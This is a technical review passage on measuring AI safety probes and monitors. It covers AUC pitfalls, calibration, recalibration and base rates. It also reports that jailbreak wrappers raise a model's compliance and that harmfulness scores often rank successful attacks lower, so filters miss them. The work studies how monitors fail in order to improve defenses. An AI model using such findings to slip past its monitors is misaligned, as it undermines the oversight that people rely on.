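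Another option is to compare scores with measured behaviour rates instead of single outputs. Kortukov and colleagues, for example, report the average absolute difference between predicted and measured rates.

### Pooled and within-prompt AUC

Most published AUCs pool the outputs of all prompts. Some of the pairs then compare two outputs of the same prompt, and the rest compare outputs of different prompts. If $w$ is the share of same-prompt pairs,

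$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{cross}}, \qquad w = \frac{\sum_i P_i N_i}{\left(\sum_i P_i\right)\left(\sum_i N_i\right)},$$

where $P_i$ and $N_i$ count the outputs of prompt $i$ with and without the behaviour. A score read before the reply is identical for all outputs of a prompt, so every same-prompt pair is a tie and the within-prompt AUC is 0.5 by construction. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, for instance, predict behaviours such as deception from activations on the prompt and assign each score to all four sampled answers.

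Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, failing one task once and the other nine times. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has a pooled AUC of 0.90 and a within-task AUC of 0.50. Same-task pairs make up 18% of the comparisons in this example, but their share shrinks quickly as tasks are added. With 100 prompts, 10 samples each and evenly spread failure rates, it is about 0.6%. In one of the paper's datasets, with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, it is 0.07%. The pooled AUC therefore barely measures how well a score distinguishes between outputs of the same prompt.

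Bulut's probe had an AUC of 0.849 when attempts at all problems were pooled. This was close to the 0.84 that an earlier study had reported as evidence that an attempt's success can be predicted from its first few tokens of reasoning. Bulut then compared attempts only with others at the same problem, using 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. The AUC fell to 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527, apparently because the probe had learned which problems were hard rather than which attempts would succeed.

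The activations still carried a little information about individual attempts. Bulut trained a second probe after subtracting each problem's average activation, so that it could not rely on difficulty. This probe was at chance after 4 tokens and reached a within-problem AUC of 0.556 after 32. Probes fitted to one problem at a time predicted outcomes well early on in three of the 22 problems, with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, as if the model had answered without working through the problem. Failures were rare in all three, so these problems barely affect an average weighted by each problem's number of failures.

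Signals computed from finished replies do better within prompts, but their within-prompt AUC is still lower than their pooled AUC. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested how well measures of a model's certainty about its tokens predict whether its answer is right. One measure, the logit gap, had an AUC of 0.801 between answers to different questions, 0.583 between answers to the same question, and 0.799 when pooled. In agents, the signal may get stronger as the run goes on. On SWE-agent coding runs, the predictor that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built from the agent's actions had a within-task AUC of 0.54 after five turns and 0.65 after twenty, against pooled values of 0.69 and 0.75. Some of that rise could come from short runs dropping out of the comparison. On runs from another coding dataset, the within-task AUC stayed at about 0.50.

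Which AUC matters depends on the decision. Sending risky prompts to a stronger monitor requires ranking prompts, and a high pooled AUC is useful evidence for that. Choosing among several replies to one prompt by refusal score relies entirely on within-prompt ranking, and stopping runs early similarly depends on ranking runs of the same task. In replays under a fixed token budget, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that abandoning runs at the fifth turn was worthwhile only once the within-task AUC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, while early monitors had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

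Only prompts with both outcomes contribute to the within-prompt AUC. Weighting by pairs makes evenly split prompts count more, since a prompt with five refusals in ten samples contributes 25 pairs and a prompt with one refusal contributes 9. Pair weighting changes Bulut's figure only slightly, from 0.496 to 0.515. The refusal rate among a prompt's other outputs is useful for estimating the ceiling but useless as a within-prompt baseline. If six of a prompt's ten outputs are refusals, each refusal has five refusals among the other nine outputs and each answer has six. This score therefore ranks every answer above every refusal, and its within-prompt AUC is exactly 0.

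Pooling prompts from several datasets can also distort comparisons between probes. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the requests in one dataset and 20% in another of the same size. A score that only identifies the dataset has an AUC of 0.50 within each dataset but 0.80 on the pool, by the same arithmetic as before. Now take a probe with an AUC of 0.70 within each dataset. If its scores for refusals have the same distribution in both datasets, and so do its scores for answers, its pooled AUC is also 0.70. Pooled AUC therefore ranks the probe below the dataset score, even though the probe is better at detecting refusals within each dataset. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of such reversals, which are related to Simpson's paradox, and therefore does not use pooled AUC as its headline result.

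### Thresholds, costs and rare behaviours

AUC takes one case from each group, so it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. The usefulness of an alarm depends on it heavily. Suppose a detector catches 80% of cases with the behaviour and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the behaviour occurs in 1 request in 1,000. Among 100,000 requests, 100 show the behaviour and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900. Of its 1,079 alarms, about 7% are right. In general, with detection rate $T$, false-alarm rate $F$ and base rate $\pi$, the share of alarms that are right, called the precision, is

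$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The same detector would have 90% precision at a base rate of 10%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% to reach even 50% precision.

Whether 7% is good enough depends on what the operator does after an alarm. If each alarm blocks a user, the operator wrongly blocks about 12 people for every case caught. If an alarm only starts a second check, the operator can find 80% of the cases by checking about 1% of the traffic, which may be worthwhile. AUC doesn't account for these consequences. Neither does the common method of choosing the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the eight scores in the first example, this method selects a threshold of 0.4, which catches every refusal but also flags 40% of the answers. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000,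 only one alarm in 400 would be right.

A precision-recall curve reflects the base rate. It plots precision against the detection rate, which this literature calls recall, and the area under it is often computed by averaging the precision at each case of the behaviour. In the first example, the precision is 1 when the threshold reaches the first refusal, 2/3 at the second and 3/5 at the third, which averages 0.76. If each answered request were replaced by ten with the same score, the AUC would still be 0.80, but the average precision would drop to 0.43.

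A score that ranks cases no better than chance has an average precision roughly equal to the base rate, so the same value can be poor in one test and excellent in another. He and Jiralerspong therefore mark each behaviour's base rate on their charts. Because precision depends on the base rate, a value measured on a test set with equal numbers of both groups doesn't carry over to real use. The tester can estimate precision in use by putting the detection and false-alarm rates into the formula above with a realistic $\pi$, provided the test cases resemble those in use.

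### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

When a behaviour is rare, a detector is usable only at low false-alarm rates. These lie at the far left of the ROC curve, which contributes little to the AUC, so researchers often also report the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could do serious harm. Their chosen architecture had a mean AUC above 0.95 on the development data. At a 1% false-alarm rate on the test data, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes. If only 1 in 1,000 were, about 4% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

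AUC and the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate can also rank detectors differently. The probes had a higher mean AUC than Llama-3.1-8B prompted for the same task, but the prompted model caught more positive cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes are unsuitable as standalone monitors where false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using them as a first filter at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, where the probes catch far more cases and a second model can check what they flag.

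Setting a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate requires many cases without the behaviour. With fewer than 100, a single false alarm exceeds that rate. With 1,000, only ten cases score above the threshold, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 1.6%. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) uses 10,000 benign prompts and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores. That was 2.11 standard deviations above the benign mean for a harmfulness direction and 3.44 for a refusal direction. For normally distributed scores it would be 2.33 in both cases, so a threshold computed from only the mean and standard deviation would have raised too many false alarms on the refusal direction. The 99th-percentile threshold gives a 1% false-alarm rate only on similar prompts, and benign requests that sound dangerous are likely to score higher.

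The comparison is harder when one detector has no adjustable threshold. A model's own refusal, used as a detector of harmful requests, has only one detection rate, $T$, and one false-alarm rate, $F$. Comparing AUCs would be unfair because the AUC of a yes-or-no detector is $(1 + T - F)/2$. A detector that catches 32% of harmful requests with 4% false alarms therefore gets only 0.64, and a graded score could beat that without catching more harmful requests at the 4% false-alarm rate that matters. Comparing each detector at its own default threshold is also unfair, because a probe can catch more harmful requests just by flagging more requests overall.

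Mishra and colleagues solve this by matching the false-alarm rates. They set the probe's threshold so that it flags exactly as many benign requests as the model refused, then compare the share of harmful requests each catches. Across their 15 models, scores from the last template token caught 44% and the models' own refusals caught 32%. Part of that difference arose because their string matching missed some refusals, so errors in the behaviour labels can distort a matched comparison too. Matching also adds uncertainty, because the number of benign refusals varies between sets of prompts. A confidence interval for the difference should therefore be computed with the threshold reset in every resampled set.

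## Measuring calibration

A score can rank cases well and still be wrong about how likely the behaviour is. Suppose a probe for refusal gives 100 sampled outputs a score of 0.9 and another 100 a score of 0.1, and 60 of the first group and 5 of the second turn out to be refusals. The AUC is 0.81, but an output scored 0.9 has a 60% chance of being a refusal and one scored 0.1 has a 5% chance. A score $s$ is calibrated if its values match the observed frequencies:

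$$\Pr(\text{behaviour} \mid s = p) = p \quad \text{for every value } p \text{ that the score takes.}$$

Calibration matters when someone weighs a probability against the harm of a mistake. If a missed case is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm, flagging an output is worthwhile when the probability of the behaviour is above $1/(1+c)$. With $c = 0.5$ the threshold is 0.67. An operator who trusts the 0.9 will flag all 100 outputs in the first group, although their real rate of 0.6 is below the threshold.

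Calibration also matters when a decision compares scores from different probes. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) built a router that sends each maths problem to the model with the highest $\hat{p}_m - \lambda c_m$, where $\hat{p}_m$ is a probe's estimate that model $m$ will solve the problem, $c_m$ is the model's cost and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to cost. If the estimates for one model are too high, the router picks that model too often, even if each probe ranks the problems well.

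### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram groups cases into bins by score and plots the share of cases in each bin that show the behaviour against the bin's average score. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The example gives two points, (0.9, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.05), both below the diagonal, so the probe overestimates refusal in both bins. The diagram should also show how many cases each bin holds, since a rate measured on a few cases is unreliable.

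Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{s}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of cases, $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of cases in the bin that show the behaviour, and $\bar{s}_b$ is their average score. In the example, ECE is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.175$.

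ECE doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low, or how well they rank the outputs. A probe that gave all 200 outputs the overall refusal rate, 0.325, would have an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.5. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score for comparing many probes because a probe close to chance easily gets a low ECE.

Binning can hide errors too. Suppose half the cases in a bin from 0.6 to 0.7 have a score of 0.61 and a real rate of 0.50, and the other half have a score of 0.69 and a real rate of 0.80. Both the average score and the average rate are 0.65, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE. Equal-width bins can also leave most cases in one or two bins. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) instead uses 20 bins with equal numbers of predictions.

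Small test sets inflate ECE, because the formula counts chance deviations in either direction as error. With ten equal-width bins and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfectly calibrated score has an expected ECE of about 0.10 on 100 independent cases and 0.03 on 1,000. An ECE of 0.08 is therefore no evidence of miscalibration on 100 cases but clear evidence of it on 1,000.

### Brier score and log loss

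The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2$$

In the example, 155 outputs have an error of 0.1 and 45 have an error of 0.9, so the Brier score is $(155 \times 0.01 + 45 \times 0.81)/200 = 0.19$. Replacing the scores 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.6 and 0.05 reduces the Brier score to 0.144. The AUC stays at 0.81 because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

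Log loss is the average over all outputs of $-\ln s_i$ if the output has the behaviour and $-\ln(1-s_i)$ if it doesn't. It penalises confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does. A refusal scored 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum, whereas no case can add more than 1 to the sum of squared errors. A single refusal scored 0 makes the log loss infinite.

| Scores for the two groups | AUC | ECE | Brier | Log loss |
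|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.175 | 0.190 | 0.600 |
| 0.6 and 0.05 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.436 |
| 0.325 for every output | 0.50 | 0 | 0.219 | 0.631 |

Both measures are best on average when the score equals the true probability, so a probe can't improve its expected result by exaggerating. Their weakness is that they mix calibration with ranking. When every case in a bin has the same score, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

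$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{y}_b - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{separation}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{base rate}}$$

For the original scores this is $0.0463 - 0.0756 + 0.2194 = 0.190$. The reset removes the first term and leaves the others unchanged.

The last term makes Brier scores hard to compare between test sets. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of cases, giving every case a score of 0.01 produces a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks excellent even though it doesn't distinguish between cases. Testers should therefore report the constant score's Brier score alongside the probe's. In the earlier example, the Brier score is 13% lower than the constant's for the original scores and 34% lower for the reset ones.

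### Recalibration slope and intercept

Another test asks how the scores would have to change to fit the outcomes. It fits a logistic regression to the log-odds of the score, $\text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(y=1) = a + b\,\text{logit}(s)$$

A calibrated score has a slope $b$ of 1 and an intercept $a$ of 0. A slope between 0 and 1 means the scores are too extreme, a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough, and a negative slope means the ranking is reversed. The intercept moves the whole fitted curve up or down. The example has a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.27, so on the fitted curve an output scored 0.5 would have a 22% chance of being a refusal.

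The slope can reveal a problem that barely affects ECE. Luo and colleagues tested a score for harmful prompts that had an AUC of 0.985 and an ECE of 0.045 on data like its training data, but a slope of 0.545. Ignoring the intercept, a prompt scored at 99% would have about a 92% probability of being harmful, which matters to anyone who uses the score to skip further checks. The score comes from a tree-based classifier on attention features rather than a linear probe, and its labels describe the prompt, not the reply.

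Slopes below 1 are common in probes trained on little data. A linear probe can often separate a few hundred training examples perfectly. Training then keeps increasing the weights, which lowers the loss by pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1, unless the penalty on large weights is strong enough to stop this. A more flexible probe can make calibration worse. With 600 training examples per domain, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found substantially higher calibration error for small neural networks than for linear probes in every domain.

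The slope and intercept describe only one kind of distortion. If a score is accurate near 0 and 1 but too high in the middle, the fitted line may look acceptable, so the reliability diagram is still needed.

### Single outcomes and behaviour rates

Single outcomes can't show whether a score is right for each prompt. Suppose the 100 outputs scored 0.9 come from ten prompts with ten samples each. The model might refuse every prompt six times in ten, or it might always refuse six of the prompts and never refuse the other four. After the reset to 0.6, the score is calibrated over these outputs in both cases, with a Brier score of 0.24. No score computed before the reply could do better in the first case, but a better probe could bring the Brier score down to zero in the second.

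Repeated samples distinguish the two situations. If prompt $i$ has score $s_i$ and a measured behaviour rate $r_i$ over $k$ samples, then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}(s_i - y_{ij})^2 = (s_i - r_i)^2 + r_i(1-r_i).$$

The first term measures the probe's error in estimating a prompt's refusal rate, and the second measures the variation between samples of that prompt. If the model refuses every prompt 60% of the time, the 0.24 comes entirely from variation between samples, but if it always refuses six of the prompts and never refuses the other four, the 0.24 comes entirely from the probe's error.

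The second term is the same for every probe that reads only the prompt. When each prompt has the same number of samples, ranking these probes by Brier score on single outcomes therefore gives the same order as ranking them by squared error against measured rates. Paganelli and colleagues use the single-outcome Brier score, with five samples per problem, to choose the layer and penalty strength for their probes.

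Measured rates have sampling error, so even a score equal to every prompt's true rate $p$ has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/k$ against them, or 0.025 for $p = 0.5$ and ten samples. Subtracting $r_i(1-r_i)/(k-1)$ from each prompt's squared error removes this error on average, though the corrected total may be slightly negative by chance. Sampling error also affects the average absolute difference, which Kortukov and colleagues report for their sentence-level probes. At the same rate and number of samples, a score equal to the true rate has an expected absolute difference of about 0.12.

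A reliability diagram can use either per-prompt refusal rates or individual outcomes. With equal numbers of samples per prompt, averaging the rates gives the same points as pooling the outcomes, but the error bars have to come from resampling whole prompts, as they do for AUC. If the 100 outputs scored 0.9 were independent, their 60% refusal rate would have a standard error of 0.05. If they come from ten prompts with ten samples each, six that the model always refuses and four that it never refuses, the standard error is 0.15.

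A probe can also learn directly from success rates. Lugoloobi and colleagues fit success rates with squared error and single outcomes with logistic regression. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fits some probes to accuracy measured over 50 samples per question. Linear regression on rates can predict values below 0 or above 1. Paganelli and colleagues clip predictions to that range, which makes them valid as probabilities but doesn't make them calibrated.

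### Recalibrating a score

Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept to labelled outputs and replaces each raw score $z$ with $\sigma(a + bz)$. It works on any numerical score, so it can turn a difference-of-means projection into a probability. In the example, it changes 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.05. Its two parameters are enough to match the two groups exactly.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single parameter $T$, which is equivalent to Platt scaling with the intercept fixed at zero. In the example, log loss is lowest at $T = 1.78$, which changes the scores to 0.775 and 0.225. The first group's score moves closer to its real rate of 0.6, but the second group's moves further from 0.05. This leaves the ECE unchanged at 0.175, although the Brier score falls to 0.174. Both scores are too high, and no single $T$ can correct both because temperature scaling moves them either both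 towards one half or both away from it.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and, wherever a group has a lower observed rate than the group below it, merges the two and gives them their combined rate. It also produces 0.6 and 0.05 in the example. On very small samples it fits noise. For the eight requests from the AUC example, it assigns 0 to the lowest three, 0.5 to the next four and 1 to the highest, and that 1 is not credible because it is based on a single refusal. Merging also creates ties, which raise the AUC from 0.80 to 0.87 without adding any information.

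The data for recalibration must be separate from both the probe's training data and the final test data. A probe's scores on its own training examples are too extreme, so a map fitted to them would not suit its scores on new data. Splitting the test data between recalibration and testing leaves fewer cases for each, which favours simpler methods. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to detect whether a supplied medical answer is correct. They fitted each recalibration method to about 100 examples and tested it on another 100. Averaged over four models and four writing styles, ECE was 0.341 for the raw scores, 0.234 after isotonic regression and 0.135 after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression probably overfitted. With only 100 test cases, even a perfectly calibrated score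 could have an ECE not far below 0.135, so it is hard to say how much miscalibration remained after Platt scaling.

A recalibration map is reliable only for cases like those used to fit it, and picking out replies because they have low scores can be enough to break it. Luo and colleagues tested this with new kinds of prompts. They fitted Platt scaling to a held-out part of their original data, where it cut ECE from 0.045 to 0.009 and brought the slope to 1.019, and then applied the same map to other data without refitting it:

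| Test data | AUC | ECE before | ECE after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.065 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.146 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Round-trip translation into English | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.171 | 0.76 | 1.49 |
| Base64 encoding | 0.507 | 0.708 | 0.283 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The map quadrupled ECE on the round-trip translations. The slopes before and after imply that it multiplied all log-odds by about 0.51, which was roughly right for the original data. For the translated prompts the right factor was 0.76, so the map moved their scores too close to 0.5. On the base64 prompts, ECE fell by more than half even though the score could no longer distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones.

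On WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, the slope became almost exactly 1, but ECE remained at 0.146. The remaining error is therefore probably that the scores are too high or too low overall, which a change in base rate would cause.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

Probe training sets often contain equal numbers of cases with and without the behaviour, while in use the behaviour may be rare. A score calibrated at one base rate $\pi$ is then too high at a lower one, $\pi'$. Bayes' rule gives the correction in terms of odds:

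$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9:1. If the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, the base-rate odds of the behaviour fall from 1:1 to 1:99. The corrected odds are therefore $9/99$, or 1:11, which is a probability of about 8%.

The correction assumes that the base rate has changed but that the distribution of scores among refusals, and among answers, is the same as before. This assumption may fail because rare cases in real traffic may look quite different from the examples in a balanced training set.

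The score must also be calibrated before the correction is applied. In the running example, the base rate is 32.5%, and a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.6 after recalibration. If the base rate drops to 1%, applying the formula to the raw score gives 16%, but the correct answer, using the recalibrated score, is 3%.

On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same number to every score, so it changes the intercept but not the slope. A tester with a small labelled sample from the new population can therefore keep the slope and refit only the intercept. *PROBE* (2026), a system for running language-model queries over large collections, uses a related method to estimate how likely each item is to match a query. It fits one slope to two samples but gives each sample its own intercept, because their base rates may differ.

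Luo and colleagues measured how much of the miscalibration came from the base rate by reweighting each test set so that harmful and benign prompts counted equally, as in the training data. On WildJailbreak, this reduced the ECE of the original score from 0.366 to 0.149, so the base rate accounts for much of the error there. After a similar reweighting for a score based on the refusal direction, the threshold chosen on the original data was still far from the best threshold for WildJailbreak.

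### Probes on forecasting models

Sarfati and colleagues tested calibration on sampled outputs in their July 2026 study. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to answer questions about future events. It reads retrieved news articles, reasons in text, and gives an answer with a stated probability of being right. The probes predict whether the answer will turn out to be correct. The training data had one sampled response per question, and the test data had ten responses to each of 302 questions.

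The researchers tried probes at all 36 layers and seven points in the reasoning, with three kinds of pooling. Attention probes ranked responses well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes ranked responses about equally well and were much better calibrated. These probes multiply learned projections of each activation together and average the products over all tokens. The paper gives no ECE for the attention probes on this model, so the size of the difference in calibration is unclear.

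The best covariance probe read layer 21 at the end of the reasoning. It had almost the same AUC as the model's stated confidence (0.756 and 0.758) but a lower ECE (0.044 and 0.093). Stated confidence was too high: responses at about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right 44% of the time, even though the prompt stated that the probability would be graded by the Brier score. Because each question supplies ten related responses, even a perfectly calibrated score could have an ECE of about 0.02 to 0.06 in this test, so the probe's remaining error may be mostly noise. On questions from two other sources, the probe's ECE was also lower than that of stated confidence (0.064 and 0.089 on one, 0.140 and 0.178 on the other).

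The advantage of covariance probes may not carry over to other models. On two open GLM models from Zhipu AI, Sarfati and colleagues report these results for the probes they selected, without recalibration:

| Model | Probe | Probe AUC | Stated-confidence AUC | Probe ECE | Stated-confidence ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Mean pooling | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Attention | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

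The lowest ECE of any probe on GLM-4.5-Air was 0.097, from a linear probe, so attention pooling barely worsened calibration there. The number of parameters doesn't explain the result on the forecasting model either. A covariance probe of the size used there has over 60 times as many parameters as an attention probe, yet it was better calibrated. *Future Confidence Distillation* found that extra flexibility hurts, but with 600 training examples, far fewer than the covariance probe had.

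These comparisons favour the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labelled answers while the stated confidence was not recalibrated. In a separate test on competition maths, the researchers recalibrated the alternatives. For a Qwen3-8B model trained to state calibrated confidence, isotonic regression on that confidence gave an ECE of 0.125, lower than the probe's 0.143, although the probe had the higher AUC. The paper also gives this difference as 0.040, which doesn't match the two values. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe had an ECE of 0.083, compared with 0.270 for the best recalibrated alternative, which was based on token probabilities.

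### Calibration on new kinds of data

A probe's calibration is often the first thing to degrade on unfamiliar data. Paganelli and colleagues trained probes on English maths problems and tested them on translations into nine languages. The probes still ranked problems usefully, but the same predicted probability no longer corresponded to the same actual frequency in every language. Spreading the same amount of training data across all ten languages reduced ECE by 38% to 69%, depending on the model. Using these probes to route problems between models achieved a 0.7% higher success rate at 13% lower estimated cost than always using the model with the best average.

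McKenzie and colleagues found similar variation in their probes for high-stakes conversations. Most of their calibration curves lie above the diagonal, meaning that the probes underestimated the stakes, but the shape differs between datasets. Calibration was especially poor on two datasets. The curve for medical dialogues is noisy because that dataset has only 86 test conversations. On the mental health dataset, the probes also ranked conversations poorly, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the probes never learned what counts as high stakes there.

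The labels in that study are GPT-4o's ratings of the stakes, so the curves show how well the probes match those ratings, not how well they predict what the model did next. The test sets are also easier than real traffic because McKenzie and colleagues removed conversations with middling ratings. Scores that are too low on these balanced test sets could be too high in real use if high-stakes conversations are rarer there.

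Poor calibration also affected how they combined the probe with a second monitor. They wanted to send the second monitor the conversations the probe was least certain about. If the scores had been calibrated, those would have been the conversations scoring closest to 0.5. Because they weren't, they sent the conversations closest to the median score instead. That rule needs no labels, but it finds the uncertain cases only if about half the conversations are high-stakes. If 1% were, the median conversation would almost certainly be low-stakes.

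## Does the signal predict the act or only the label it was trained on?

Many probes learn from labels that describe the prompt. A probe that separates harmful prompts from benign ones almost perfectly may still be useless for predicting which harmful requests the model will answer. Luo and colleagues distinguish three claims about a score, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
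|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The score ranks cases by its training label | New prompts with that label |
| Outcome validity | The score ranks cases by what a named model does, according to a named judge | Outputs from that model |
| Decision validity | A fixed threshold keeps its detection and false-alarm rates | Cases from the population where the threshold will operate |

A signal that predicts its training label well may not predict what the model does. Suppose a score ranks all 100 harmful prompts in a test above all 100 benign ones, and the model produces harmful output for 27 of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones. The AUC for the label is 1, but the AUC for harmful output among the harmful prompts could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how the score ranks those 27 against the other 73. Including the benign prompts can hide a bad result. If the 27 have the lowest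 scores in the harmful group, the AUC within that group is 0, but across all 200 prompts it is 100/173, or 0.58, because the 27 still outrank the 100 benign prompts.

A signal can rank prompts well and still classify them badly, because a fixed threshold depends on the scores' values and not just their order. Luo and colleagues set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on benign prompts from BeaverTails, the source of their training data. On WildJailbreak, the AUC for harmful intent was still 0.850, but that threshold caught only 3% of the harmful prompts. A threshold chosen on WildJailbreak itself would have caught 25%.

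### A harmfulness score tested on real outputs

Luo and colleagues tested outcome validity with a score for harmful intent. They trained a classifier on the model's attention to a fixed place in the prompt, using 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts. With a fixed place, adding text to a request doesn't change where attention is measured. Most attention-based scores use positions that depend on the prompt's text, so added text changes both the content and the place of the measurement.

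They then took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and paired each with a version inside a jailbreak wrapper. They used five types of wrapper, each on 20 harmful and 20 benign requests, so the presence of a wrapper did not indicate the label. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to both versions of the harmful requests with greedy decoding, and Llama Guard 3 classified each reply as harmful or not.

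| | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to the 100 harmful requests | 5 | 27 |
| AUC for harmful intent | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUC for a harmful reply, harmful requests only | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Wrapping made the model more likely to comply and narrowed the gap between the average scores of harmful and benign requests from about 0.65 to 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the wrapped harmful requests, a randomly chosen successful attack scored higher than a randomly chosen failed one only 22% of the time (95% interval 10.9% to 34.3%). The ranking was also reversed for the plain requests, so the wrappers probably didn't cause the reversal, though the plain requests produced only five harmful replies.

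One plausible reason is that Llama refuses more reliably when its activations clearly mark a request as harmful. The attacks that succeed would then be the ones with low harmfulness scores. Luo and colleagues hypothesise that wrappers weaken the features the score uses and separately change the processes that determine whether the model complies, but their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

The score carries information about the outcome, since reversing its sign would give an AUC of 0.78 among the wrapped harmful requests. But a filter using the reversed score would block benign requests first, because they tend to have the lowest harmfulness scores.

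Several checks make it unlikely that the reversal is an artifact of the method. When Luo and colleagues sampled five replies per prompt at temperature 1, the AUC stayed between 0.20 and 0.25. The AUC was 0.149 for a score computed from attention without inserting anything into the prompt, and 0.248 for one based on how strongly the activations favoured refusal words. With labels from Qwen3-14B, the stricter second judge, it was still 0.220.

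Differences between the wrapper types explain part of the reversal, because types that succeeded more often tended to have lower scores. Adjusting for each type's average raised the AUC to 0.333, with an interval from 0.236 to 0.444. Three of the five types produced only two successes each, so comparisons within those types rest on little data.

Results vary more on other models. With scores computed from each model's own attention, the AUC was 0.078 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.470 for Mistral-7B. The Qwen figure is based on ten successes. Mistral answered 68 of the 100 harmful requests even without a wrapper, so its replies are weak evidence about attacks that overcome a refusal. Seven stronger attack methods on Llama gave AUCs from 0.19 to 0.49 with Llama Guard as the judge, though two of the seven were slightly above 0.5 with the second judge. No interval lay entirely above 0.5 for any of these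 combinations of model, attack and judge.

A valid measure of harm can also fail to predict whether an attack succeeds. Llama Guard, given only the prompt, separated wrapped harmful requests from wrapped benign ones with an AUC of 0.840, but its AUC for predicting which attacks succeeded was 0.507, close to chance. This is probably because it flagged nearly all the harmful requests, so most of them had tied scores.

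### What a filter based on the score would block

Luo and colleagues also set the filter's threshold at a nominal 5% false-alarm rate on benign BeaverTails prompts; the actual rate on other benign prompts from the dataset was 5.7%. Among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, the filter blocked 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway (42.5%) and 4 of the 27 that succeeded (14.8%). At a nominal 10% false-alarm rate, it blocked 59 of the failures and 8 of the successes.

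At the 5% setting, the filter still cut the number of harmful replies from 27 to 23, about 2.6 times the reduction from blocking prompts at random with the same false-alarm rate. But the share of prompts that led to a harmful reply rose from 27% before filtering to 35% (23 of 65) among those the filter let through. This increase depends on the mix of prompts, which were all harmful in this group. After Luo and colleagues added an equal number of wrapped benign prompts, the rate of harmful replies was 0.7 percentage points higher than under random blocking, instead of 8.4.

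The reversed ranking explains only some of the successful attacks that the filter missed. At the 5% setting, Luo and colleagues attribute 53% of the misses to requests that the filter would have passed even without a wrapper, 23% to a general drop in scores after wrapping, and 24% to the reversal. At the 10% setting, the reversal's share rises to 53%.

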